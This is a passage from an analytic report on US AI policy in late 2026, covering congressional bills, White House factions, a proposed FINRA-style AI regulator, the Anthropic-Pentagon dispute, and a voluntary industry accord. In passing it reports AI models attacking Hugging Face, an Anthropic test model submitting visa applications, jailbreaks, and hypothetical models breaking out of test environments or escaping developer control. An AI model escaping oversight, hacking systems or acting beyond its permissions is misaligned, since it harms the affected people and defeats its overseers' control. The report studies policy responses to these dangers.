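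The FRONTIER Act would do so for outside audits and incident reporting, two of the main subjects of the California recommendations, although the shutdown power might survive. A ban on new duties would especially threaten the recommendations that California has not yet made law. In November, Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as a minimum, leaving states free to demand more.

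Newsom said in the same announcement that the federal government had failed to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight". But Trump's administration had temporarily banned an Anthropic model, which is more than California had done to any frontier developer, though critics could fairly call the voluntary framework inadequate.

### Ossoff, Obama and the next presidential race

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in Georgia, which Trump won in 2024, made one of the broadest demands. At a campaign rally the weekend before the posts, he said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and "lead the world toward an AI treaty".

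Colvin placed Ossoff's speech among the Democratic responses to Trump's claim that he was the only guardrail AI needed. But Ossoff spoke before Trump made that claim on Monday, so he could not have been answering it. Ossoff did attack Trump, saying the president "calls us fools for worrying". That description fit Trump's earlier dismissals of AI risk, but it fit the posts even better.

Ossoff's inspectors would be a big change from the voluntary framework. Without a new law, a president would need either the companies' permission or a broad reading of existing powers to put them in place. The inspectors would probably depend on legislation, so Ossoff was right to include it on his list. The treaty would take even longer because it would need China's agreement and the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

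Ossoff also blamed Washington as a whole, speaking of an "ancient establishment, barely capable of email". In Athens, Georgia, on Sunday 13 September, he said the "crushing weakness of our politics" was filling people with dread, the Associated Press reported. Ossoff was 39 and a possible presidential candidate, so an argument about elderly politicians suited him. But age is a poor guide to who understood AI. Bernie Sanders, 85, had spent more effort on the subject than most of his younger colleagues.

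Former President Barack Obama advised Democrats privately. Basu cited a New York Times report of 13 September, the day before the posts, that he was urging them to make AI a top priority. The Associated Press added that he was encouraging presidential hopefuls to develop a "very clear plan". This was sensible advice, since Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but had not agreed on what to do about it.

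The plans that followed were quite different. Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator and another possible candidate, said he would introduce a bill to create a fund, paid for by AI companies, for workers disrupted by the technology. Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other Democratic senator, called AI "a true existential threat" and wanted a bipartisan select committee that could subpoena witnesses. Kelly's fund might help people who lose their jobs, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes. Gallego's committee could gather evidence about both problems, though Congress would still have to act on it.

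### What voters told pollsters

Colvin reported that polls suggested a growing partisan divide over AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them "more concerned than excited". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this. Democrats had become more alarmed over the previous few years, while Republicans had become less so.

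Another Pew poll from June found that about seven in ten adults expected AI to cause job losses in the United States over the next 20 years, up seven percentage points since 2024. Pew published its analyses in the week of Trump's posts but had asked the questions before the Hugging Face attack, so the results can't show how people reacted to the attack or to Trump.

Pew's partisan gap does not mean that Republicans were content with the pace of AI, since a Republican may enjoy using AI every day and still think the companies are moving too fast. Respondents may also have had different concerns in mind, such as jobs, schools or electricity bills rather than a rogue model.

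Neither question asked people to judge Trump's handling of AI or to rank AI against other issues, such as the cost of living. That matters for the midterms because a voter may fear AI, trust Trump to deal with it, and choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

### Did AI affect the midterms?

Little in the campaign suggests that AI decided many races on 3 November. Colvin found in September that potential presidential candidates were eager to talk about AI, but that it mattered less in many local contests. In New York's closely fought 17th Congressional District, a crowd cheered on 16 September when the Democratic candidate, Cait Conley, promised to ban data centers. But nobody at the rally directly mentioned AI's wider risks.

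Michigan's Senate race was an exception. At a town hall on 11 September, before Amodei's essay, Democratic nominee Abdul El-Sayed called AI an existential risk and said, "We need to all hit pause." He wanted to halt frontier research, create a new regulatory agency and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to consider the public as well as their shareholders. He also wanted to ban using AI to deny medical care, make hiring decisions or fire a weapon.

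His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted slower development but did not propose a complete halt. Michigan voters who wanted AI to slow down could therefore choose either man, so the result cannot show whether the public supports a slowdown. It may give some indication of how much of a slowdown voters would accept, but even that is doubtful because the race was also about other issues.

California's result is also weak evidence of whether voters cared, because Democrats usually win statewide elections there and Becerra made his promise about shutdown powers after he had won. During the campaign for governor, he did support public funding for CalCompute, a state project to give more people access to computing power for AI.

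AI companies probably affected one election earlier in the year. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, lost a Democratic primary for Congress that summer after AI companies spent millions of dollars to defeat him. Other things may have contributed to his loss, but the race showed that a candidate who supported AI rules could face well-funded opposition. Colvin reported that some people in local races feared similar spending.

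That fear makes it harder to judge voters' interest in AI from how little candidates said about it. Candidates may have avoided the issue because voters were not interested. But if they avoided it because they feared the industry's money, voters may have cared more than the speeches suggested.

Bores had another explanation for why people talked about data centers instead. He said data centers were the first place where AI was "meeting democracy", so people were putting all their concerns about the technology into those fights. This is plausible, because residents have a vote on data centers that they don't have on AI models. But some residents may object only to higher electricity bills. To find out, a pollster would need to ask opponents whether they would still object to a data center that used no extra power or water.

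## Who inside the administration disagreed, and over what?

Trump said on 14 September that AI needed no new guardrails, but senior officials in his administration had spent months planning some. They had met "almost daily", according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). According to an account from The Atlantic, relayed in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were open to regulation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government to stay out of the way, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with Anthropic.

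Hegseth does not clearly belong on that list, because an official can dislike Anthropic and still want the government to test AI models. The administration was arguing about at least three things: whether to regulate AI at all, which office should be in charge, and how to treat Anthropic. Reporters learned most of what they know about these disputes from anonymous sources, who usually favor one side.

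### Whether to regulate at all

The argument became public in May, when the White House was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a medicine, so a true equivalent would require government permission for each model. Wiles and Sacks were among those who quickly played the idea down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

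Wiles also wrote on X on 6 May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She said this under her own name, unlike most of what reporters attributed to her, and it does not suggest much enthusiasm for regulation.

On 21 May, Trump scrapped a planned executive order on AI after Sacks phoned him to object. Two senior White House officials then told Politico anonymously that the West Wing had split into three camps, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, another summary of the Politico report, placed people as follows:

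- Sacks wanted a hands-off approach so that American companies could compete with China.
- Hegseth wanted "greater barriers" around models such as Mythos, because he feared China could take the technology for itself.
- Bessent and Wiles wanted minimal regulation, but also wanted companies to volunteer an early look at their models so that the government could check them for risks.

Being "open to regulation" therefore meant something modest in May. Senator Thune's draft bill, which would let the government block an unsafe model, went much further. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that called for voluntary early access, which was roughly what Politico said Bessent and Wiles wanted.

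The New York Times gave Sacks more credit in September. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), an 18 September summary of the Times report, says Sacks gutted an order that would have required government safety checks for new AI systems. But the officials Politico cited had described the May draft as voluntary. If they were right, Sacks delayed the order by less than two weeks and perhaps softened it, whereas the Times account has him defeating mandatory testing.

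The Times also reported, again citing unnamed insiders, that AI failures over the summer had led some officials who once favored unregulated growth to admit that AI-enabled cyberattacks, dangerous biological uses and interference with military systems no longer seemed far-fetched. That would explain why people in an administration so committed to AI were meeting about guardrails almost every day.

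Trump's own worry was apparently economic. Insiders told the Times he feared that any pause in AI-driven growth could send the wider economy tumbling, which is a reason to keep building. Raw Story also described a debate inside the administration over whether AI itself could destabilize the economy, a concern that instead favors caution. The reported details mostly support the fear of a pause.

If Trump was mainly protecting the markets, his talk of a hoax may be weak evidence of what he believes. His advisers could also use that concern to argue with him, because an AI-enabled attack on the banks would hurt the markets too. Bessent had made a similar argument to Wiles. She was receptive to his concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

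### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

Bloomberg reported that by July Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, a more ambitious idea than an early look, and that Wiles was reviewing it. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Trump had not yet seen the plan.

The plan's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund it, and those that deal with the public generally must belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

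The idea of copying FINRA for AI had come from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He published his proposal on 14 July, three days before Bloomberg's report, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would fund the body, and a board of independent technical experts would review their models. Government agencies and the national laboratories would help design the tests, such as those on hacking and biological weapons.

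The administration had not settled which tests its own version would use, who would pay, or what exactly the SEC would do. But suppose it had followed FINRA closely, and a company wanted to release a model that was unusually good at finding holes in software:

1. The industry body would already have written a test and a passing standard, and the SEC would have approved them.
2. The company would submit the model, and the body's experts would test it.
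3. If the model failed, the company would add safeguards and try again.
4. If the company released it anyway, the body could fine or suspend the company, which could appeal to the SEC.

AI companies liked the idea of a standing body partly because it would also restrain the government. A company would at least know the test before it finished its model. In June, Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic, which took two models offline, and OpenAI had changed its newest model at the government's request. Both companies called the demands excessive. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described the government's approach as improvised and doubted that even the government thought it was working.

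Bloomberg's sources said the plan was also meant to appease Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking. This helps explain why Hassabis's proposal won praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, as supporters of a FINRA for AI. Wiles's position is less clear, because she reviewed the plan but may not have backed it.

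A single body would fix one weakness of the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies choose their own verifiers. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a body that depended on their fees would find it much harder to fail a model from its largest funder.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them (Fortune, 2026), but it regulates securities, and an AI model is not a security. A body that could punish companies without their consent would probably need an act of Congress. Trump could set up a voluntary body by executive order, but companies could leave it, as they could the June framework.

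Even with a law, the courts might object to a private body having so much power. In August, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) explained that courts accept private regulators that stay subordinate to public officials, but that closer supervision brings more of the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Such a delay is tolerable for a brokerage, but much less so if an AI model is already hacking into hospitals.

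A draft executive order for the plan circulated inside the administration over the summer and then stalled, according to two people who had seen a draft and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials were still debating the idea at the start of September, before Trump's post.

### Why Sacks wanted no new regulator

Sacks had given up his day-to-day role in AI policy by June, but the scrapped May order showed that he could still change Trump's mind with a phone call. His position is the best documented because he openly opposed a new AI regulator. In early September, he told G20 ministers by video, "There's already, I think, a thicket of laws that apply to AI." Speaker Johnson made almost the same argument later that month.

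He also thought regulation would protect the biggest companies. In July he wrote on X that the leading closed labs, which keep their models on their own computers, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" (quoted in Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). The dispute that week was over restrictions on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but the worry also applies to an AI version of FINRA. If the tests required developers to be able to cut off dangerous users, no open-source model could pass.

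Sacks's other argument was about China. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivaled more expensive American ones, he called it "concerning" and blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. In May he had told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that the real task was to harden American systems against them.

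Sacks was right that an American regulator could not make a Chinese company submit its models, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were American. His advice to harden American systems also supports testing American models early, since defenders can repair the software holes that a model finds.

Sacks's warning about regulatory capture is strongest against a body that the leading companies would fund. A public regulator with its own budget would be less vulnerable to capture, but he did not want that either.

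The administration seemed to agree with Trump about AI regulation abroad while still arguing about it at home. Before the G20 meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press other countries not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. Administration officials had not yet decided whether to create one in the United States.

### Commerce, OSTP and the question of who was in charge

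That G20 meeting, held in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, also exposed a rivalry between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on technology. The Axios report *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the two as competing for influence over AI policy. Commerce was in the stronger position because it controls export rules and houses the government's AI testing center. An unnamed source described OSTP as a shop of "thinkers" without such powers.

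Some of the friction was petty. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, ran the first day and interviewed Musk, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg by video. Lutnick, who ran the second, told Axios that he had wanted interesting people "but only in person". One source said Musk would have come in person if the offices had coordinated better. Another disputed this, saying Musk's team had always preferred video.

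A more serious mix-up was about data centers. According to one source, officials had planned to avoid the subject because of the midterms and because Chinese representatives were in the room, but Kratsios raised it with Musk.

A White House spokesperson told Axios, "This is fake news," and said Commerce and OSTP were jointly leading a productive summit. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." Both statements came about two weeks before the posts and were about how AI policy was being run, so they are not denials of the later reports about Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick.

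Axios's evidence for the rivalry is weak in places, with anonymous sources contradicting each other about Musk's travel plans. But a split agenda and two sets of celebrity guests suggest that the offices were at least not working closely together.

Kratsios and Lutnick may have wanted much the same policy on regulation. Kratsios credited American progress in AI to "flexible policy frameworks" that encourage private investment, and Lutnick reportedly wanted Washington to stay out of the way. They could still disagree about who should carry out the policy, which matters because Commerce can act against a company, while OSTP can mostly only advise.

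Treasury had its own turf fight with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office coordinates defenses against hacking. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent was privately alarmed in May at the slow progress on AI policy and thought a top cyber official was moving too slowly. By June, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. White House spokesperson Liz Huston responded on the record that the president's team was "working closely together", a phrase repeated in the September denial.

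Accounts differ on whether anyone was in overall charge. According to Raw Story's summary, the Times found that no single official coordinated AI policy and that Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, rarely took part. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after Wiles left her job, called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months.

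Both can be true if Wiles coordinated AI policy only because she was chief of staff. Bloomberg noted that she usually joined a policy debate only when it had become a political risk for Trump and required cooperation among many agencies. She could bring departments together, but a chief of staff has many other duties, and the arrangement lasted only as long as she held the job.

### How to treat Anthropic

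Hegseth's break with Anthropic began with a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon open-ended authority to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of American citizens, according to Quartz (2026). The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk and telling military contractors to stop using Claude for government work. Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the company sued.

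In this dispute, the company was trying to limit the government, whereas in September Amodei asked the government to limit companies. An official could therefore side with Hegseth, believing that elected leaders and not a supplier should decide how the military fights, and still want safety tests for every frontier model. That principle is reasonable, but it only justifies buying from someone else. It does not explain why refusing certain uses makes a company a danger to the supply chain.

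Wiles and Bessent tried to repair relations with Anthropic. They met Amodei on 17 April, while the government was still fighting his company in court, and both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Axios relied on people briefed on the meeting. An unnamed Trump adviser said Wiles had become involved because "everyone's complaining".

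Relations with Anthropic had been improving, but they worsened in June. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Bessent because he was concerned that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's most powerful models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Administration officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honor the new executive order. "They screwed us," one official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), speaking for colleagues who had wanted to give the company a chance. It is odd that Anthropic lost two products for failing to honor the June order, since the order was voluntary.

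Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the export controls on Anthropic, which seems inconsistent with The Atlantic's description of him as wanting Washington to stay out of the way. He may have objected to standing rules for the whole industry but not to acting against one company when he saw a specific problem. He may also have been carrying out what the White House wanted. An unnamed senior official praised him afterward for "fixing a problem". In either case, a company would have had more reason to fear him than his reported views suggest.

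The Pentagon did not follow its own policy consistently. In mid-July the Air Force warned contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month contractors learned that they could ignore the warning for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) also found that the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's Defense Department, had kept using Anthropic's models despite the ban, even though the department was treating the company as a security risk. The agency's senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

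### What the posts did to each side

Sacks gained the most from the posts. Trump rejected new limits on AI, as Sacks had urged in May, July and early September. But Trump went further than Sacks by calling the larger danger a hoax. Sacks had warned on television that AI models would soon have dangerous hacking abilities, and he wanted the country to prepare for them. Trump's dismissal makes it harder to win support for those preparations.

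Bessent and Wiles lost ground on their next step, an AI version of FINRA, but kept their previous one, the voluntary framework. The FINRA-style body would have been the kind of new control Trump said the country did not need, and the draft order for it had already stalled. The voluntary framework was safer because Trump boasted on the same day about the powers he already had. The argument continued after his posts. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), published on 6 October, still described Wiles and Bessent as supporters of some oversight and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as wary of it.

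Michael's wariness about regulation is compatible with Hegseth's reported wish in May for "greater barriers," because Hegseth was worried about China obtaining a powerful model. An official can want to keep a model from China and still want American companies to build the next one as fast as possible.

Commerce probably came out stronger as well, though no report said so. Lutnick administered export controls, one of the few powers the government had already used against a frontier model, so his department stood to gain if the government relied on existing powers. An SEC-supervised regulator might have taken over some of that work. Kratsios had less at stake, since he had already been promoting a light approach and the posts gave his office no new powers.

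The Times reported that Amodei had fallen out of favor with the White House entirely after his essay, while Altman and Musk, who had backed parts of it, were still in regular contact with Trump. This suggests that Trump objected partly to Amodei himself. Amodei's loss of favor also made the essay's proposals harder for Bessent or Wiles to defend, because a rival could dismiss outside audits as Anthropic's idea.

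Nobody outside the White House could be sure how firm Trump's position was. On 23 September, Thune said in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails, though Thune had reason to be hopeful because he wanted to save a bill. Two days later, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and described the White House and its allies as isolated in resisting ground rules. Existing AI policy, however, included a framework that Bessent and Wiles had supported and export controls that Lutnick had signed.

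## Did the reactions change federal policy?

On 25 September 2026, Gold said that even Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, differed from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Within three weeks, Trump had signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, and a new White House task force was planning a system for companies to report dangerous incidents. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

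Politicians were only part of the pressure on Trump. AI companies disclosed more hacking incidents in September, and on the 28th OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Trump might have done much the same even if no member of Congress had reacted.

Trump took one small step with China during Xi's visit to Washington in late September, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). One government could presumably use it to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped its developer. Sanders had asked for much more, a treaty to pause advanced AI. On 29 September, Trump played down even the channel, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

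### The White House meeting of 29 September

Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House on Tuesday 29 September with a group that included Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. Trump signed a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of the industry's leaders: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Amazon did not sign it.

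That morning, Trump had promised to "never stifle" the technology. After lunch he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call. Two weeks earlier he had mocked Amodei, one of those people, as a fake angel. His answer also has the same weakness as his claim that a smart president was the only guardrail, because both depend on who is in charge, and companies replace their chief executives too.

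Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that he called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Both men could cite the text in support, since it left safety to the companies, as Sacks wanted, but added that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. By signing a document that allowed for future rules, Trump conceded more than he had on 14 September.

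In remarks his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson called the meeting one of the most historic ever held in the building. He had proposed the meeting before Trump's posts, so the idea was a response to the executives' warnings.

Two weeks earlier, he had cited the House task force's 2024 report as a sign that lawmakers were prepared. But he now said much of what Congress produced that year "has now been rendered obsolete" because the frontier labs were so far ahead.

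Johnson had also offered a House vote if there was a solution, which he hoped to get by bringing the companies together. After the companies met and reached an agreement, he called it a "first step" and promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation.

### What the companies agreed to

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". If a company's new model kept trying to break out of its test environment, the company's own controls should catch the problem first. Internal auditors and an independent outside auditor would then examine how well those controls worked, and a committee of the board of directors would read both sets of findings.

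Under the terms AP and Axios described, the board could still release the model without having to tell the government or the public, and the accord carries no fine. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that a court could not enforce it. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

Amodei had asked on 12 September for outside audits, international coordination and a slower pace, and the accord gave him a form of outside audits. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that reducing the risks would require liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between companies. The accord might help a little with the race, since six competitors made the same promises, but none of them can easily check whether the others keep them.

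The administration had a better argument for the accord than the one Trump gave. According to Curi, officials including Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, believed that audits and reports made directly to a company's board could have serious consequences under securities law. Once an auditor has warned directors about a danger, a company that hides it from investors risks a lawsuit, so the directors have a personal reason to read the report carefully.

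But a company can avoid misleading investors by admitting the danger and carrying on. Basu wrote, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning may protect a company from its shareholders, but it doesn't help a hospital that an AI agent has hacked.

### "The height of irresponsibility"

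Democrats objected mainly that the accord was voluntary. Jeffries told reporters that it was "entirely unenforceable" and let the industry police itself while its own leaders warned of grave danger. He said his opponents "want no regulation" and called that "the height of irresponsibility". He also said Congress should act in the current session rather than leave the problem to the next (Prior, *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*, 30 September 2026).

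Jeffries was right about enforcement. "No regulation" fairly described what Trump and Johnson were offering that week, but not the position of all Republicans. On the day of the meeting, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing of AI models before release, on national security grounds. The administration itself had used export controls against Anthropic in June.

In the Senate on 29 September, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Altman provided some evidence against Schatz's argument when he said OpenAI would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from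 private investors, so it remained under the pressure Schatz described.

### Where the bills stood after the meeting

Schatz was speaking in support of a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who asked the Senate that day to pass it by unanimous consent. Kennedy had tried the same shortcut for his kill switch on 16 September. Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to:

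- give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

The first requirement would make the voluntary framework legally binding and lengthen the government's early look, which the June order limited to 30 days.

Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. He said it would give the board and Commerce too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws. His complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have a number or a hearing. He added that Congress must not legislate "in a closed manner", which is hard to reconcile with his own private talks on an AI bill.

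Within two weeks, one Republican senator had blocked two bills for mandatory AI safety rules, one from each party. Neither attempt to pass them led to a recorded vote, so the Senate's support for either bill remained unknown.

Cruz said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on their bill about catastrophic risks. Everett and Gold reported the same day that the talks had stalled. Both accounts may be true, since negotiators can keep talking without getting closer to a deal. Hawley was planning another bill, on AI companies' liability, while the testing program he had proposed with Blumenthal had not yet received a vote.

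The House could not take up Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act or Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act that month because Johnson had sent members home until 9 November. Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. Otherwise, he told reporters, Congress should take up the issue in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of a new Congress. Kennedy had already predicted that passing a bill then would probably be impossible.

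On 18 November, days after the House was scheduled to return, Newsom called on Congress to adopt California's rules, which suggests that none of these bills had become law by then. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Most of these bills were older than Trump's posts, so they are poor evidence that the reactions changed anything. Warner's bill is the most likely exception. He brought it to the floor before it had a number, so it was probably new. He also said he had not talked to a single senator who thought Congress could stand still.

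### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name came from an executive order he had signed on the day of the White House meeting, directing federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government had adopted the term by 18 November, though some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate.

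The new term also blurred a useful distinction, because officials had to use it both for the superhuman AI that Kennedy and Paul had argued about and for a chatbot that helps with passport applications.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They were to report to Trump and Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

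Curi described the group's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The group brought together people who disagreed, such as Bessent and Michael, and had 120 days to recommend a policy. Clayton's main job is coordinating intelligence agencies that often compete with one another, which is good preparation for this role. He also used to chair the SEC, which would have supervised Bessent's proposed AI regulator, so he would understand that plan.

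None of the task force's four leaders came from Commerce or OSTP, possibly to end the rivalry between the two offices. But Commerce still ran the government's reviews of AI models, so the task force would need the department's cooperation.

Trump had also limited the group in advance. Kupor told Curi that it would work under the president's orders not to create a bottleneck for innovation. Kupor opposed a detailed law because legislators would write it from "a static set of knowledge" that could soon be out of date. This is a real problem with a technology that changes every few months. Congress usually handles it by setting the goal in law and letting an agency update the details, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act would work.

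He suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. A health agency could then handle medical uses and a financial regulator could handle trading. It is less clear which agency would be responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control, since that danger is not specific to any one industry.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report would cover hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure; biological dangers and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to the danger Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. Sacks, the administration's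 best-known opponent of new AI regulation, co-chaired the council in September.

The group's plan for incident reports went further. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael was to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

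The task force's request that companies report incidents was the closest the administration came to adding a guardrail after Trump said the country needed none. It resembled the reporting requirements that Trahan and Warner wanted. Companies had reason to take the request seriously, because Commerce had shown in June that it could take a company's models off the market. But because no law requires the reports, it is unclear what offense a company would commit by reporting an incident late, and the next administration could drop the system.

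If the 120 days began with the October meeting, the task force had until about 12 February 2027 to make its recommendations, which left about ten weeks as of early December. It was not yet clear whether the task force had reconciled the factions or whether they were just continuing their dispute within it.

### The voluntary framework

The September reactions did not prompt the framework for early government access to new models. Trump's June order set a 1 August deadline for completing it, and a White House official said the administration met that deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Trump's September posts did not stop the framework either. By 6 October, the Commerce Department had conducted voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had added Google to the reviews.

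As it prepared to brief the large AI companies, which had not yet seen the framework's details, the administration would not say whether it planned to publish them. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons might be dangerous in themselves. But the government could publish the procedure without the tests, including which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, a company outside the briefings has little basis for deciding whether to join, and Congress can't tell whether the framework is strict enough to make a new law unnecessary.
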